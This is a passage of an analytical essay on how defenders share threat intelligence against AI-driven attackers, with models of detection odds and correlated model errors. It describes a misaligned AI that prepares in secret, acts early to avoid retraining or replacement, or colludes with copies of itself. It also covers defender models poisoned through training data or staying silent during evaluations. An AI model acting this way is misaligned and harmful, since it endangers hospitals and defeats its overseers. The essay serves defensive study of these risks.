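Counting how often AI agents make the same claim may be no better. Plotnikov and colleagues at the company Sola Security examined 656 relationships between computer systems that agents had proposed while investigating security problems at 21 organisations. An expert accepted 42% of them, and the number of times agents had proposed a relationship did not predict whether the expert would accept it. These claims were about how systems connect, so the result might not hold for claims about attacks.

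Waiting for agreement also gives the attacker more time. In the worm model, waiting for three detectors instead of one roughly triples the infections by the time the alert goes out. With daily doubling and one-day alerts, the final losses rise from 2.6% to about 8%. A hospital could limit both risks by matching its response to the evidence, for instance by recording traffic to a suspicious address after one report and blocking it after a second, independent one. Park and colleagues similarly recommend that an agent treat a plan as provisional if it depends on one claim the agent cannot check.

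### When the next attack looks different

Even a true alert is useless if the next attack no longer matches it. Li and colleagues found that internet addresses rarely recur in threat feeds. This may be partly because feeds miss many attacks, so an address could recur without anyone recording it.

Attackers' methods probably recur much more often, but the evidence for this is weaker. Vasan and colleagues describe such reuse without giving a rate. Emeksiz and colleagues linked most of the attacks they studied to vendors' published research, but they had excluded attacks with no public signal. None of these studies reports what would be a better measure, the share of victims attacked with a method that an earlier victim had already described.

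Attackers who change web addresses can still repeat other details that defenders can search for. *Contagious Interview* (Milenkoski, Madabushi and Kinion) describes a North Korean campaign in which attackers pose as recruiters and trick job applicants, mostly in the cryptocurrency industry, into installing malware. At least three of their fake recruitment sites had different addresses but the same page title. Blocking one address would have missed the other two, but searching for the title could have found all three. The title was the more durable clue only because the attackers were careless, since page titles are also easy to change.

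Guan and colleagues showed with an experimental worm that language models make it easier to vary an attack. But the AI attack tools in CISA's December 2026 advisory still used familiar techniques. So far, AI seems to help attackers change their files and combine known methods, and there is less sign of entirely new kinds of behaviour. This could change as models improve, and CISA's evidence would not include attacks that defenders failed to recognise.

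The usual reply is to share descriptions of behaviour, because an attacker's goal limits how much their behaviour can vary. Anyone who wants to steal patient records has to find them, read them and send them somewhere, whichever program they use, so one good description could cover all ten methods in the earlier illustration.

However, useful descriptions are hard to write. Ten of the 18 practitioners surveyed by Vasan and colleagues had difficulty translating what they saw into the standard vocabulary of attack techniques. Language models recognised some techniques that fixed rules missed, but struggled to support every claim with evidence from the logs. If a model adds a technique that the attacker never used, other defenders may waste time looking for it.

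The attacker can also behave differently while defenders are watching. Galloway and colleagues found that more than 800 files uploaded to VirusTotal within 90 days in early 2025 contained addresses belonging to particular vendors' sandboxes. A file that recognises a sandbox can avoid doing anything harmful there, so the vendor has no bad behaviour to describe. When the researchers simulated this evasion, 25% fewer vendors received the resulting intelligence. It rarely fooled the vendors at the centre of the sharing network.

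A false description of behaviour can also do more harm than a false address, because it may match tools that every administrator uses. A community that moves from sharing traces to sharing behaviour would therefore need stricter checks on who sends what.

### Attackers who read the warnings

Anyone can read a public feed, and a private group with thousands of members is unlikely to keep every attacker out. Attackers who read the warnings can see which of their servers defenders have found and stop using them. They can also learn which ones nobody has noticed.

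Milenkoski and colleagues watched the North Korean recruiters use shared threat intelligence to check on their own websites and servers. On 11 March 2025 the security company Validin published an article about a related hacking group. About a day later, the attackers began opening free accounts on Validin's research platform. They looked up their own websites, sometimes less than an hour after the sites appeared on a public list, and seem to have shared the results with colleagues on Slack. They also checked new servers before acquiring them, probably to avoid any that defenders had already flagged.

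Despite all this reading, the attackers made only a few small adjustments and didn't remove the clues that linked their sites. When a hosting company shut a site down, they quickly set up another. The campaign affected more than 230 people between January and March 2025, according to log files left exposed on the attackers' servers, so they may have seen little need to hide better.

The researchers suggest that the way the attackers were organised was partly responsible. North Korean teams have to meet yearly revenue targets, so each has a reason to protect its own servers and outdo the others instead of cooperating on a general overhaul. Though the case is good evidence about these attackers, it is weak evidence about an AI, because an AI controlling all the servers might have no such rivalries and could change them all within minutes of a warning.

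Attackers can also expose themselves by reading threat intelligence. Validin blocked the attackers' first accounts after about 15 minutes but left a later one open so that it could watch. The attackers' 57 different search terms revealed some of what they cared about. Galloway and colleagues point out that their method of putting a unique code in each file could also help trace leaks. A sharing group could adapt this method by giving each member a slightly different version of a sensitive report. If the attacker reacted to a detail that only one version contained, the group would know which member's copy to investigate.

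An attacker can learn from security products as well as from feeds. According to SecurityWeek, the security company SentinelOne says that ransomware groups and other criminals try to get access to its products, which can help them evade detection. An attacker with its own copy of a product can test an attack against it without alerting any other customer.

The most worrying alerts show how to carry out an attack. *Exploit hijacking* (Raiciu, Handley and Rosenblum, 2006) analysed this risk for Vigilante's alerts, and Costa and colleagues cite it when they call the risk limited. The original worm is already spreading and the alert protects its recipients within seconds, so a new worm would find few machines that were neither protected nor already infected.

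An AI model can turn a security fix into a working attack long before most organisations have installed the fix. How much an attacker gains from reading a warning therefore depends mainly on how quickly the recipients act on it.

A captured member can also expose the other members. Costa and colleagues warn that a worm could spread much faster if an infected machine revealed which others belonged to the network. They therefore preferred to connect members through dedicated relay machines, so that capturing one member would not reveal any other vulnerable machine. The equivalent precaution for an ISAC would be to protect its membership list and members' reports of unrepaired weaknesses.

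Keeping warnings within a small group would make them harder for attackers to read, but fewer defenders would benefit. Secrecy matters less when a protection works even if the attacker knows about it. For example, an attacker who learns that a stolen password has been cancelled still can't use it. Descriptions of how defenders recognise an attacker need more care, since they help the attacker avoid being recognised.

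### Waiting and striking everywhere at once

Shared detection works only if someone notices an attack before it reaches everyone else. A misaligned AI that understood this could prepare in secret and then attack all its targets at once. No victim could then warn the others in time, however quickly it shared what it had seen.

Costa and colleagues simulated a partial version of this, in which a worm started with 10,000 of 75,000 vulnerable machines (13%) already infected. No alert could have protected those machines. As the share attacked at the start approaches 100%, alerts become useful only for recovery, for example by telling victims how to remove the intruder.

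No one has observed an AI delaying an attack to avoid being stopped. The argument that one might do so assumes that an AI would do better to wait if it expected defenders to stop it after an early attack. But waiting is also risky for the AI, because its developer might replace or retrain it and defenders might repair the flaws it planned to use. An AI that expected to lose its chance could act early, even if its plan was likely to fail.

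One reply is that preparation leaves traces. Suppose an intruder has to enter n organisations in advance and stay there for T days, and that each organisation has a chance h of noticing it on any given day. If the organisations notice independently, the chance that nobody does is about

e^(−hnT)

Mandiant's median of 122 days for detecting espionage corresponds to an h of about 0.57%. An attacker that hid in sixty hospitals for 30 days would have about a 1 in 27,000 chance of going unnoticed. If it were 20 times harder to detect, that chance would rise to 60%. But if the same stealthy attacker hid in 1,000 organisations, its chance would be about 1 in 5,000. Each target a patient attacker adds therefore increases its risk of being detected.

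This calculation probably favours defenders too much. Mandiant's figures include only intrusions that somebody eventually found, and organisations with the same security product may all miss the same intruder. The hospital that finds the intruder also has to describe it well enough for the others to find it in their own systems. Sharing is still especially valuable in this case, because a single discovery could ruin months of the attacker's preparation.

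An AI might not need to break into its targets in advance. It could collect a list of targets and a set of unknown flaws, then attack all the targets on the same day. Its preparation would leave far fewer traces in the hospitals' systems, so defenders would have to rely on repairing the flaws before the attack or on the AI's developer noticing what it was doing.

An attacker may also find it hard to avoid rehearsing. Real networks are full of old software and local changes that an attacker can't see from outside, so an untested plan is likely to fail in many of them. Practising on a real network would give defenders a chance to notice. The experimental worm supports the claim that untested plans often fail, since it failed in more than half of its attempts to exploit a machine. But a plan with a 44% success rate would still be a disaster if it hit every hospital at once, and an attacker can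 do much of its practice in private. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, built its Firefox attacks without touching any victim's computer.

Less careful AI systems may show warning signs before a more careful one acts. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology expects loss of control to emerge gradually and proposes that defenders watch for seven kinds of behaviour, including deception, attempts to avoid shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources. Its scale runs from level 0, where nobody has seen any of these behaviours, to level 5, where people can no longer correct the system.

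The incidents of 2026 give this reply some support, because the agents made little effort to hide and their developers learned from what they did. But one of the incidents, the break-in at Hugging Face, is hard to place on the scale because it began in a test and harmed a real company. Level 1 covers behaviour that appears only in research and controlled tests, while measurable harm is a sign of level 4.

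Some systems fail early, but others may not. If developers correct only the misbehaviour they can see, they might be left with systems that hide it better. There is no direct evidence for this argument either. Early failures also help only if they lead to action, and the first signs at OpenAI did not.

### What copies of one model have in common

An AI attacker might consist of thousands of copies of one model, whereas the members of a human hacking group have different skills and habits. Because the copies share the same training, they may tend to choose similar tools, organise their work in similar ways and make the same mistakes. If so, a good description of one copy's behaviour could help defenders recognise the rest, even when the copies use different servers and files.

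The OpenAI incidents, in which agents repeatedly turned to improvised message boards, provide some incidental evidence for this. But the agents were doing similar tasks in similar conditions, which could explain much of the resemblance. None of the studies discussed here tested whether defenders can recognise a model by the way it breaks into computers. A model might also be able to vary its habits deliberately, much as it can rewrite a file.

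Defenders who all rely on similar models may miss the same attacks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models on standard tests and found that pairs of models often gave the same wrong answer. In one extreme case, two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors. Defenders who all choose the best models available may therefore be choosing the ones most likely to share blind spots.

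These were general tests, so they don't show how often models miss the same attacks. Park and colleagues provide closer evidence. When a false article was the only source on a security puzzle, GPT-5.3 and Gemini each accepted its claims in all nine cases, and Claude did so in all five cases they tested it on.

Shared blind spots can remove most of the benefit of having many detectors. Suppose that n defenders each miss an attack with probability q. In a fraction c of attacks, they all make the same judgement, and otherwise they judge independently. The chance that all of them miss the attack is

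cq + (1 − c)qⁿ

If ten defenders each missed 30% of attacks independently, all ten would miss a given attack about six times in a million. If they shared a single judgement half the time and judged independently otherwise, all ten would miss about 15% of attacks. Adding ten more defenders with the same model would barely change this.

Different kinds of detector would help more. Costa and colleagues observe that it is difficult for an attack to evade many different detection methods at once, and they designed Vigilante so that any of them could raise an alert. A hospital could combine a language model with fixed rules and fake passwords. An intruder that tried a fake password would be detected even if every model had classified its behaviour as harmless.

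A defender's model might also recognise an attack and fail to report it. Safeguards can cause this, like those that blocked Hugging Face's analysis of its own attack, and so can tampering with the model's training. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) demonstrates with simplified data that an attacker could make a model misclassify security alerts by adding examples to its training data. It cites research suggesting that the number of harmful documents needed stays roughly constant as models grow, so a larger model would not necessarily be safer.

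A defender's model might also stay silent because it shared the attacker's aims, though this is the most speculative possibility. If training gave a model unintended aims, every copy might have them, including the copies guarding the hospitals. OpenAI's agents did cooperate without instructions, but that isn't evidence that a model assigned to guard a network would betray its owner. A language model flagged the attack on Hugging Face, so one AI doesn't automatically overlook another. But nothing suggests that it was a copy of the attackers' model, so the case is weak evidence about whether a model would report its own copies.

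Defenders could test for such silence by staging harmless attacks and checking that their models report them. But a model that recognised the test might report attacks only while it lasted. The Institute for Security and Technology lists evidence that some AI systems already change their behaviour when they detect an evaluation. Defenders would be safer if a different company's model, or a simpler kind of detector, also monitored the same logs.
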